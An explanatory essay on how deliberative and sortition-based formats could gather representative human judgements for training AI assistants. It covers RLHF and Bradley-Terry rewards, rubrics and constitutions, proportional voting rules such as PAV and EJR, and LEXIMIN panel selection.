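# Deliberative formats for collecting representative human judgements to train AI models

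## What is being collected, and where does it enter training?

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad steps. They first train a large language model to predict text, which makes it fluent and well informed, and then adjust it using human judgements about how it should answer. The people who supply these judgements, called raters here, usually work alone. Some researchers and developers have asked whether raters should deliberate first, by receiving balanced information and arguing with each other before they record their judgements. They hope these judgements would represent the wider public better than ordinary ratings do.

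A developer might want 100 people to decide how its assistant should respond when a user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. The assistant could present only the main arguments on each side, present them and then give a verdict, or decline to discuss the matter. A program can check a sum or a piece of code but not this choice, so people have to judge it. The developer can ask the 100 people to compare answers, write a rubric, or propose general principles, and each of these enters training at a different point.

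### Comparisons

In a comparison, a rater sees a user's question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. These choices are called preference data. The standard way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune the language model on example answers. Next, they use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

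The step from choices to scores normally runs through the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60 of the 100 people prefer the answer with a verdict to the balanced one, the gap in scores that reproduces a 60% chance is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. That gap seems to record the group's division faithfully, but the last stage of training can undo this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal outcome of that stage, in which a setting β controls how hard training pushes towards high scores. A model that began by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the verdict 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% at 5 and 98% at 10. With β at 10, the assistant therefore rarely gives the balanced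 answer that 40 of the 100 people preferred.

The reward also depends on which answers the raters compare. If the refusal is added to the pool, the 60 might rank the verdict first, balance second and refusal last, while the other 40 rank balance first, refusal second and the verdict last. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with full data and a separate score for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. With these rankings, the verdict wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. Balance wins only 40% against the verdict but 100% against refusal, an average of 70%. The balanced answer now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind and a majority still prefers the verdict to it.

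Few real datasets hold close to 100 opinions on one pair of answers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) complain in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that public preference datasets typically have a single rater per item or merge several raters' judgements into one label. When developers merge by majority vote, a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split produce the same label. This loses a significant amount of information. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two well-known datasets, and that simple error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

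Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices. The 100 people still do the same task, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the 40.

### Rubrics and principles

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt. Our 100 people might agree on three: the answer gives the strongest argument on each side (3 points), states no view of its own (2 points), and names a source for its figures (1 point). During training, a language model typically marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat this weighted sum as the basic form.

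*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts, each with a rubric of about seven yes/no criteria that experts had curated. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then slipped. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved the most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. One run proves little, but a group that cares about the substance of the immigration answer has reason not to assume that all its criteria will affect the model equally.

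The developer may not keep the group's weights either. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that infers a single underlying quality from which criteria an answer meets. The paper reports a gain of 1.7 points in average criterion score over a standard training method. The model assumes that all the criteria indicate one shared quality. That is plausible for a medical answer but much less so for a political one, where "takes a position" and "takes no position" may reflect rival ideas of what a good answer is.

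Principles are even more general. A constitution is a written list of principles meant to apply to all prompts. Shan and Shao regard constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, except that a constitution is fixed before any prompt arrives, while a rubric is written for a particular prompt. In the original Constitutional AI method, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. Then a model, instead of the human rater used in RLHF, compares pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons supply the reward. The 100 people might contribute one sentence, such as "on contested political questions, present the main views fairly and do not take sides", without looking at any answers.

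*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can read and dispute a list of principles in a way that they cannot dispute thousands of crowdworkers' clicks, which makes such a list attractive to anyone who wants public input. Collective Constitutional AI has already used a list written by the public in training. But someone or something has to work out what "fairly" means for a given answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that the model does this, drawing on the text it was first trained on. If the 100 people meant something unusual by the word, the model will not learn that from their sentence.

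Comparisons have the opposite weakness, since they specify the case but not the rater's reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask what that means. The rater preferred the longer answer because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed snarky. An outsider who saw only the choice would guess that the rater liked the extra detail. Likewise, some of the 60 who chose the verdict on immigration may value directness, while others may simply have agreed with the verdict, and those two motives call for quite different assistants.

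People also raise different concerns depending on the form of the question. Bell and colleagues examined the reasons raters gave for their comparisons alongside general statements people had written about how AI should behave. The raters' reasons were mostly about directness and helpfulness, while tone, fairness and safety came up much more in the general statements. A developer who collects only one form will probably miss some of what participants care about.

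### From a survey to a joint text

Any of these judgements can come from a plain survey, in which each of the 100 people answers separately. The developer can instead let them talk first and then have each person answer in private. *Cicero* (2018) describes an early crowdsourcing system that worked in roughly this way. It paired workers who had given opposite answers, let them argue in a chat window, and had them reconsider. Discussion moved people towards the correct answers to its tasks, but the immigration question has no correct answer to measure against.

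The discussion can also end in a text that the group writes together. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), raters who disagreed about a case discussed it and then proposed a guideline for similar cases, where earlier systems would have asked them for a label. The Bradley-Terry formula needs choices between answers, so a joint text has to enter training as a rubric or a principle instead. A joint text also shows dissent only if someone writes it in, whereas private judgements leave the developer with 100 records that show 40 people dissented.

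Some projects fall between these. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, recruited 44 people from four underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants first rated six to nine chatbot exchanges alone on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. Groups of four to six then talked for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers, not the participants, turned the conversations into rules for a chatbot, and outside experts on the communities reviewed the rules.

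A deliberative format, then, is the full design of such a process, and a developer has to decide at least the following:

- recruitment: whom to invite, and whether by lottery, quota or open call
- information: what participants read and hear beforehand, and who checks it for balance
- grouping: how many people sit together, and whether each group contains both sides of the argument
- rounds: whether people talk once or several times, and whether they stay with the same companions
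- recording: what people write down (choices, ratings, criteria, a joint text), when, and whether others can see it

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, the best-known formats outside AI, differ on these questions. By default, ordinary rating work uses hired raters who read an instruction sheet, work alone and give their judgement with a click in a single round. These defaults are hard to inspect because, according to Xu and colleagues, developers of major models have published almost nothing about their raters' backgrounds or training since 2022.

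### Why add discussion?

One reason for this extra effort is that raters may not already have the preferences their clicks are supposed to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual pipeline's assumption that they do, and that disagreement is therefore noise that enough clicks will average away. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people have relevant considerations but form a preference on the spot from whichever ones the wording brings to mind.

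Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters do the same by searching two datasets for cases where one person had scored near-identical items more than once on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and in 36% in PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful a request is. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of hellos three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. Perhaps it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other, which is very close to the choice our 100 people face.

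The team then sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 to a lack of attitude, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to misreading the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The 44 cases were chosen because their scores had changed, so the proportions describe unstable answers, not answers in general, and the team sorted them by its own sense of what a person could plausibly care about. The PluriHarms reversal may also be partly due to the scale, because consistent raters gave higher harm scores, and a person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. Still, the Kanye example is hard to dismiss,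 and the problem is probably worst on contested questions.

This argument for deliberation is weaker than it first appears. The paper suggests that views "may crystallize with deliberation" only for its category of real but unsettled attitudes, which accounts for one case in 44. Discussion won't give people a considered judgement (the view a person holds after information and argument) about an exchange of hellos. Deliberation is more promising for the 14 constructed preferences. A rater who wavers between "balanced" and "evasive" could hear arguments for both readings before scoring, and Bergman and colleagues likewise expect that exposure to other perspectives helps people understand their own preferences. But discussion can also construct a preference from whatever the most fluent participant said. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help distinguish preferences they had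 come to understand from those the discussion had constructed.

### What the raters are for

Whether the 100 people need to resemble the public at all depends on why the developer is consulting them. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

In the role he calls extension, raters stand in for the developer's staff, who cannot judge every answer themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. On this view, the 100 people should think like the company's policy team and don't need to represent the country.

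In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it does not know. If the developer wants to know a fact, such as how immigration affects wages, raters' expertise matters more than how closely they resemble the public. If it wants to know whether an answer would hurt someone, Coyne argues for a diverse sample over a proportionate one, because people in the affected position may notice harms that others miss. A handful of recent immigrants could then matter more than their share of the population would suggest. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, a proportionate sample is the natural choice, and the finding is the 60–40 split itself, which is lost if only the winning verdict is kept.

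The third role is authority. Here the 100 people are something like a small legislature, whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees. Nobody elected them, so their authority rests on random or representative selection and on the developer's agreement to be bound. Coyne assigns political controversy to this role. His example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but he thinks the choice to state it still calls for democratic input. He also thinks authority cannot be combined with extension. A developer that screens out raters who disagree with it, or overrules them afterwards, removes the independence that gave them their authority. If it still advertises the result as the public's decision, it shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide.

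Whether deliberation is a good idea also depends on the role the judgements play. If a developer wants to know what the public thinks today, discussion makes the sample less representative, because by the end the 100 people have read and heard things that everyone else has not. If the developer wants facts, discussion can correct mistakes, but it also makes people's errors less independent, and the classic argument for trusting majorities relies on that independence. The case for deliberation is most natural when the judgements are treated as authoritative, since few people would want a legislature to vote without a debate. Even then, the judgements represent what the public might conclude after hearing the same information and arguments, which may differ from what it would say if asked tomorrow.

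## How can one tell whether a collective input is representative?

A developer who calls the input from its 100 raters representative could mean that the raters resemble the population, that their recorded judgements match the population's views, or that the principles they chose give every sizeable group its share. These claims need different evidence, and a project can easily satisfy one and fail another. For example, if the raters are a perfect cross-section of the country but 80 of them outvote the other 20 on every principle, the resulting constitution will contain nothing the 20 asked for.

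Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word "representative" through more than a century of statistics and politics. They find people using it for typical cases, for proportionate miniatures of a population, and for samples that merely include everyone. They decline to choose a best meaning, which is reasonable for the word in general, but a developer defending a particular claim has to choose one.

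### Raters who resemble the population

The usual check compares each group's share of the raters with its share of the population. If women are 51% of adults and 47 of the 100 raters, the gap is 4 percentage points. The largest such gap across all categories is a serviceable measure of how closely the raters resemble the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) set limits on these gaps in advance. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of US adults, so a group that makes up 20% of adults had to fill between 18% and 22% of the seats. The categories covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and the largest panel that met all the limits had 145 of the raters in the PRISM dataset.

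Sana and colleagues matched one attribute at a time, so combinations of attributes may not match. A panel can have the right numbers of graduates and pensioners but no retired graduates. Matching also doesn't correct for attributes that nobody counted. They did not filter the raters by location, and the panel that matched US adults on seven attributes includes people from several locations. That seems a rather serious omission for a question about American immigration policy.

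Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling in 1895, compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one. He argued that if the contents look the same wherever one dips in, one can study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy point out that nobody can check a match on every variable, let alone every combination of variables. Matching helps only if the known attributes predict the unknown ones, as in their example that people with average left arms will have very nearly average right arms. Age and education presumably predict views on chatbots and immigration much less well, so comparing the raters' attitudes with a national survey before deliberation begins is useful.

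*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that a group making up x% of the population will, on average, make up x% of a uniformly random panel. This holds for every group, including those nobody thought to measure, but individual panels vary. In a lottery for 100 seats, a 20% minority gets between 12 and 28 seats about 95% of the time. People who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline, so organisers usually add quotas, which again requires them to decide which traits to count.

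One could instead place everyone on a map of opinion and pick the panel that minimises the total distance from each person to the nearest panel member, but this can leave a large group without a panel member who shares its position. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) recounts an example by Ebadian and Micha in which two outliers sit far from everyone else and the rest of the population is split equally between two points. The distance-minimising panel of three contains both outliers and only one other person, so almost half the population has nobody on the panel at its own position.

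### Judgements that match the public's

Even when the participants are an ideal cross-section of the population, their recorded judgements can be distorted, for example if the wording is leading or the discussion has changed people's minds. The benchmark is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers one answer to another, which Halpern and colleagues use throughout their survey. If 60% of the raters prefer one answer about immigration and 52% of the public would, the record is off by 8 percentage points.

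With more than two options, one can add up the gaps and halve the total, which gives the total variation distance. Suppose the public splits 50–35–15 between the verdict, the balanced answer and refusal, while the raters split 60–32–8. The gaps are 10, 3 and 7, so the distance is 10 points, meaning that one rater in ten would have to answer differently to match the public's split.

In practice, the developer rarely knows the public's split, because measuring it requires a separate and much larger survey with the same question. The 60% from a sample of 100 also has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the 8-point gap above could be due to chance.

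A group's judgements can still match the public's when the group does not resemble the public. Sana and colleagues also try keeping every rater and weighting each by their chance of being selected for a representative panel. The pool remains skewed, but the weighted judgements may come closer to the public's.

A collective input can match the population's comparisons perfectly and still hide how much people care. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly divided between two passionate camps, since both produce a 50–50 split. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart, so collecting a second one on a contested question reveals something important for little extra effort.

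Judgements that were representative when collected can also stop being so when developers merge them by majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the underlying voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats in head-to-head majority votes.

### A fair share of the principles

A list of five principles can't reproduce a distribution of opinion, so one needs another idea of what a fair list would be. Researchers in committee voting study this problem, usually with approval ballots, on which each voter ticks every acceptable option. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, describe many rules for turning such ballots into a chosen set of k options. Four of them matter here:

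- Approval voting (AV): the k options with the most approvals win.
- Chamberlin–Courant (CC): the winning set is the one that gives the most voters at least one option they approve.
- Proportional approval voting (PAV): a voter adds 1 point to a set's score for the first option in it that he or she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The set with the highest total wins.
- The method of equal shares (MES): each of the n voters gets a budget of k/n, and every option costs 1. Supporters of an option split its cost as evenly as their budgets allow, and the group buys the option that costs each supporter least, then the next, until nobody can afford another.

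The Method of Equal Shares (MES) can stop before filling every seat, so another rule has to fill the rest. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) identifies a class of proportional rules with strong guarantees on both total approval and the number of voters covered, provided the remaining seats are filled suitably.

Suppose our 100 raters are choosing five principles. Eighty approve the same five, which all call for presenting each side of a political question without giving an opinion. The other 20 approve five different ones, which all call for direct answers. Neither group approves any of the other's principles.

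Suppose 100 people are choosing five principles, and 80 of them approve one set while the other 20 approve a different set. Approval voting (AV) selects five majority principles, since each has 80 approvals and each minority principle has 20. Proportional approval voting (PAV) selects four majority principles and one minority principle. It gives 1 point for a voter's first approved principle, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Five majority principles score 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 182.7. Replacing one of them with a minority principle raises the total to 186.7, because the 80 then add about 2.083 points each and the 20 add 1 each. Replacing a second lowers it to 176.7. The method of equal shares (MES) also selects four majority principles and one minority principle. Each person gets a budget of 0.05 and each principle costs 1, so the 80 can buy four principles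 and the 20 can buy one.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC) is less helpful because any set with at least one principle from each list covers all 100 raters. It therefore rates one majority principle and four minority ones as highly as four majority principles and one minority one. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, 66 voters approve three candidates, 33 approve a fourth and one approves a fifth. With three seats to fill, covering everyone means giving a third of the committee to that one voter.

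### Scoring the chosen set

Two ratios measure how close a chosen set comes to the maximum that AV and CC would each reach. *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) defines versions of both that need only the ballots. The utilitarian ratio, which corresponds to AV, is the number of approvals the chosen set received, divided by the most that any set of the same size could receive. The representation ratio, which corresponds to CC, is the number of voters who approved at least one option in the set, divided by the highest such number for any set of the same size.

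The all-majority set receives 80 × 5 = 400 approvals, the maximum possible, so its utilitarian ratio is 1.0. It covers 80 of the 100 raters, so its representation ratio is 0.8. The four-plus-one set receives 320 + 20 = 340 approvals, for a utilitarian ratio of 0.85, and covers all 100 raters, for a representation ratio of 1.0.

*Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson, 2023) uses the same representation ratio but computes the utilitarian ratio differently. It assigns each simulated voter a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, including those the voter did not approve, and adds up these utilities. A utilitarian ratio of 0.85 there is therefore not directly comparable to 0.85 here.

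Neither ratio measures fair shares, since one majority principle plus four minority ones also has a perfect representation ratio. Proportionality requires a rule about how much a group of a given size can claim. With 100 raters and five principles, each principle corresponds to 20 raters. More generally, a group is T-cohesive if it contains at least T × n/k voters and they all approve at least T of the same options. Two guarantees build on this:

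- Proportional justified representation (PJR): for every T-cohesive group, the chosen set contains at least T options that someone in the group approves.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): every T-cohesive group has at least one member who approves at least T of the chosen options.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced extended justified representation (EJR) and proved that proportional approval voting always satisfies it. The method of equal shares also satisfies EJR. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) introduced a weaker condition of the same name (PJR). Any set that satisfies EJR also satisfies PJR, as *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) notes.

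PJR and EJR differ for a group of 40 raters who all approve principles P and Q and are therefore entitled to two principles on the list. Half of them also approve R, and the other half also approve S. If the list includes R and S but not P or Q, it satisfies PJR because the group has two approved principles between them, but it fails EJR because each rater has only one.

In the 80/20 example, the minority is 1-cohesive because it has exactly 20 members who agree on at least one principle, and the majority is 4-cohesive. The possible sets score as follows.

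| Chosen set | Utilitarian ratio | Representation ratio | PAV score | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five majority principles | 1.00 | 0.80 | 182.7 | fails |
| Four majority, one minority | 0.85 | 1.00 | 186.7 | holds |
| One majority, four minority | 0.40 | 1.00 | 121.7 | fails |

*The Price of Justified Representation* (2021) proves that requiring EJR need not reduce the maximum coverage, the number of raters who approve something in the set, by more than a quarter. AV has no comparable guarantee. If five separate camps have 21, 20, 20, 20 and 20 members, the camp of 21 takes all five seats and the representation ratio drops to about 0.2. Lackner and Skowron show that the ratio never falls below 0.5 under PAV, and they judge PAV the best compromise between AV and CC.

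EJR protects minorities less than its name suggests. It guarantees nothing to a minority of 19, which falls below the threshold, although PAV would still give that minority a principle and would stop only once it shrank to 16. More worryingly, EJR requires only one satisfied member per group. Suppose one of the 20 also approves a single majority principle. The five majority principles now pass EJR even though the other 19 people approve none of them, because the group of 20 has one satisfied member and the 19 are too few to count as a group of their own.

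Such passes may be common. In Mehra and colleagues' simulation, also with 80 majority and 20 minority voters, AV satisfied EJR in 99.5% of elections held without discussion. Yet on average it elected none of the options supported by a larger share of the minority than of the majority. Their explanation is that few options had a cohesive group behind them, so EJR required little. A high EJR rate is therefore poor evidence that a minority got what it wanted, and it is better to also count how many of the minority's own principles were elected.

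All these scores are also limited by what the ballot records. Lackner and Skowron point out that an unticked option may mean indifference or opposition, and that voters cannot say that two options should never win together. This is a problem for a constitution, because "withhold a view" and "give a straight answer" can each have committed supporters and still work poorly together as instructions.

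### Ballots before the discussion or after it?

All these scores depend on a set of ballots, and after a deliberation the developer can choose between the ballots raters would have cast on arrival and those they cast at the end.

Suppose the 100 raters talk for a weekend and the 20 come to agree fully with the majority. All 100 now approve the majority's five principles, which win. Judged by the final ballots, the outcome is fully representative, with both ratios at 1.0 and EJR satisfied. But this is the all-majority set again, and it includes none of the principles that the 20 supported on their first ballots.

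The 20 might instead convert the 80 or persuade them of just one principle, or nobody might change their mind over the weekend. The table assumes that the group uses AV to pick the winners, except in the last row, where it uses PAV.

| What happened in discussion | Final ballots: utilitarian, representation, EJR | First ballots: utilitarian, representation, EJR |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 adopt the majority's list | 1.00, 1.00, holds | 1.00, 0.80, fails |
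| The 80 adopt the minority's list | 1.00, 1.00, holds | 0.25, 0.20, fails |
| The 80 add one minority principle to their own | 1.00, 1.00, holds | 0.85, 1.00, holds |
| Nobody changes their mind | 0.85, 1.00, holds | 0.85, 1.00, holds |

The first three weekends cannot be told apart by their final ballots. A group that fully agrees gets full marks, whether a good argument or a slanted briefing produced the agreement. Only the group that kept its disagreement and shared out the principles fairly loses marks.

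Mehra and colleagues apply their voting rules and scores to the ballots as updated by discussion, so some of the improvement they report comes from voters growing more alike. Because consensus might come at the minority's expense, they also count how many winners the minority had supported before the discussion, with one in five as the proportionate number. This count uses the first ballots, unlike the ratios and the EJR rates.

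There is a good case for the final ballots. Deliberation is meant to let people learn, and a benchmark that treats every change of mind as a loss would count the correction of a factual mistake as a failure of representation. Perhaps the 20 wanted straight answers because they assumed the assistant had reliable figures on immigration and wages, and then an economist told them how contested those figures are. It would be odd to hold them to their earlier view. First answers may not be firm views anyway, as the inconsistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' work showed. And if the raters have the kind of authority that Coyne compares to a legislature's, the vote after the debate is the one that counts.

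One argument for using the first ballots as the benchmark is that millions of users never heard the economist, and about a fifth of them presumably still want straight answers. A developer can also check first views against a survey of the public, but cannot survey what the whole public would think after a weekend of discussion. Twenty people spread among 80 may give way because they are outnumbered, and their final ballots will then be counted as agreement. Finally, whoever chooses the briefing and the speakers can influence the final ballots but not the first, which raters cast before they arrive. A company assessing its own process therefore has an obvious interest in using the final ballots as the benchmark.

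Which ballots a developer should use depends on what it claims. It needs the first ballots to claim that its constitution reflects what the public thinks. To claim that the constitution reflects the public's considered judgement, it needs the final ballots and some evidence that the changes were considered, which the ballots alone can't provide. It could look for this evidence by asking the 20 again some weeks later, and by giving a second group of 100 the same materials to see whether the minority in that group changes its votes in the same way.

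## Who should take part, and how should they be chosen?

Before recruiting its 100 raters, a developer has to decide which population they should represent. For a question about American immigration policy, US adults are the obvious choice. For an assistant with users around the world, the population could be everyone who uses it or everyone it affects. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) chooses the affected group for a related problem, proposing that randomly selected assemblies decide, on behalf of everyone concerned, whether companies may process people's data. Representing everyone affected by a chatbot is attractive in principle but hard to do, because there is no address list of those people. The established methods work best for a country or a city, where organisers can write to residents.

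### From invitation to lottery

Sortition means choosing people by lottery. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question and make recommendations, use it in a modified form, which Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, describe. It has four steps:

1. The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people.
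2. Those who are willing join a pool of volunteers and report their age, education and so on.
3. The organisers set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on each group's seats. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
4. An algorithm randomly draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

The quotas are needed mainly because typically only 2–5% of people accept the invitation, and graduates accept more often than others. At those rates, a pool of 1,000 volunteers takes 20,000 to 50,000 invitations. Chance alone is a smaller problem. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that a plain lottery could fill a panel with graduates even if only half the population had degrees. That is a real danger for a very small panel, but with 100 seats the odds are about 1 in 2^100.

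Suppose 60% of a country's adults have no degree and 50% are under 45. The developer gets 1,000 volunteers, but only 200 have no degree, and only 40 of those are under 45. For a panel of 100, it sets quotas of 60 people without degrees, 40 graduates, and 50 people from each age group. Many different panels meet these quotas, including the two below.

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Panel A: seats (chance) | Panel B: seats (chance) |
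|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no degree | 40 | 10 (25%) | 35 (87.5%) |
| 45 or over, no degree | 160 | 50 (31%) | 25 (16%) |
| Under 45, degree | 300 | 40 (13%) | 15 (5%) |
| 45 or over, degree | 500 | 0 (0%) | 25 (5%) |

Each percentage is a volunteer's chance of a seat if the algorithm always divides the seats this way and draws at random within each row. An algorithm that always produced panels like A would meet every quota but exclude half the volunteers.

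### What LEXIMIN maximises

Older algorithms did something similar, but less extreme. One of them, which Flanigan and colleagues call LEGACY, added people one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control anyone's chance of being on it. In one real assembly with 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less. The volunteers with the lowest chances tended to be those whose traits were all common in the pool, like the older graduates above.

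Their replacement, LEXIMIN, maximises the lowest chance of selection that any volunteer has. If several lotteries tie on that, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. In the example, this leads to panel B. The quotas fix the totals, so each extra seat for an older graduate takes one from a younger graduate. Graduates in both age groups have a 5% chance each, and any other division of the seats would leave one group below that. Each of the 40 younger people without degrees, the scarce group, has an 87.5% chance.

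Real assemblies have too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, works out the fairest lottery over them, and searches for the panel that would most improve the lottery if added. It repeats this until no new panel helps. In the 110-seat assembly, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted its output into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning number live. Anyone who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%. A company that wants outsiders to trust its choice of raters could easily hold the same kind of draw.

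LEXIMIN is designed to be fair to volunteers, not to produce the most representative panel. If age and education are unrelated in this country, younger people without degrees make up 30% of adults but get 35 of the 100 seats on panel B, while older graduates make up 20% and get 25. A panel that was proportionate on every combination of age and education would cut older graduates' chance of selection to 4%, so LEXIMIN does not choose it. Its panel is 5 points off the population share for every combination, to raise the lowest chance of selection by one point. In the 110-seat assembly, Flanigan and colleagues found that some combinations of two traits were more than 15 points off under both algorithms.

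*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a newer approach that spreads the probability of selection as evenly as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. It reports favourable results on real assembly data, both for the diversity of combinations of traits and for the chance of meeting quotas that nobody had set. The second result is particularly relevant here because a developer can't list in advance every trait that might affect people's views on chatbots. If the developer already knows that a combination matters, it can add a quota for it.

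### What quotas cannot correct

Volunteers may also hold different views from non-volunteers of the same age and education. Suppose 60% of every demographic group want the assistant to give a verdict on immigration, and 4% of these people accept an invitation to take part, compared with 2% of everyone else. People who want a verdict will then make up 75% of the volunteers. Quotas on age, gender and education won't correct this, because people who want a verdict are overrepresented by the same amount in every group. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a sceptical blog post about LEXIMIN, describes the volunteers as usually very unrepresentative and says that quotas only "supposedly" compensate.

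*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* describes an algorithm that partly corrects for this bias. It gives each volunteer a chance of selection roughly proportional to 1/q, where q is the probability that the person would accept an invitation. In the example, the verdict's supporters would get half the weight of the others, which would bring them back to 60%. Organisers can't observe q, so they estimate it by comparing the volunteers with a survey of the general population, and so can correct only for traits recorded in both the survey and the volunteer form.

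A developer that compares its volunteers' attitudes with a national survey could also set quotas on those attitudes. Flanigan and colleagues note that organisers already set quotas on attributes relevant to the topic. But quotas give people a reason to claim traits that are scarce among volunteers. In the earlier example, an older graduate who claimed to be younger and without a degree would raise their chance of selection from 5% to nearly 90%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) treats resistance to such false reports as a goal for the selection algorithm, alongside equal chances. Organisers can check a birth date, but they can't similarly check whether someone really distrusts AI companies. False answers are probably less likely if volunteers answer attitude questions before they know which answers are scarce.

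### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Sana and colleagues, whose quotas the previous section described, tested whether a more representative set of raters produces a different model. They used PRISM, one of the few preference datasets that record who each rater is. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes its raters as 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including census-matched samples from the UK and the US. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that the raters came from 75 countries and that the two national samples had 300 people each, matched on age, gender and ethnicity.

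Each rater first filled in a survey and wrote two to five sentences on how AI should behave. Raters then talked to chatbots about topics they chose, scoring up to four answers to their opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-scoring model continued the conversation and offered two answers at each later turn. Sana and colleagues turned these scores into pairs of better and worse answers, which left 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters.

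They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation. They started from versions without any chat training so that earlier preference data would not affect the comparison. One model, Hard Panel, was trained only on preferences from 145 raters drawn by the LEXIMIN lottery. Another, Soft Panel, was trained on preferences from all 1,394 raters, each weighted by their probability of being selected in that lottery.

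A simple identity links the two. Let $\ell_i$ be the average training loss on rater i's pairs, which measures how badly the model fits that person's choices. Let $p_i$ be rater i's chance of selection and k the panel size. Averaged over all the panels S that the lottery could draw, the loss that Hard Panel minimises is

$$\operatorname{mean}_S\left(\frac{\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i}{k}\right) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i}{k}$$

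The right-hand side is the Soft Panel loss. With the lottery in the table above, a younger person without a degree would count 17.5 times as much as an older graduate. The 40 younger people without degrees would together have 35% of the weight, the same as their share of the seats.

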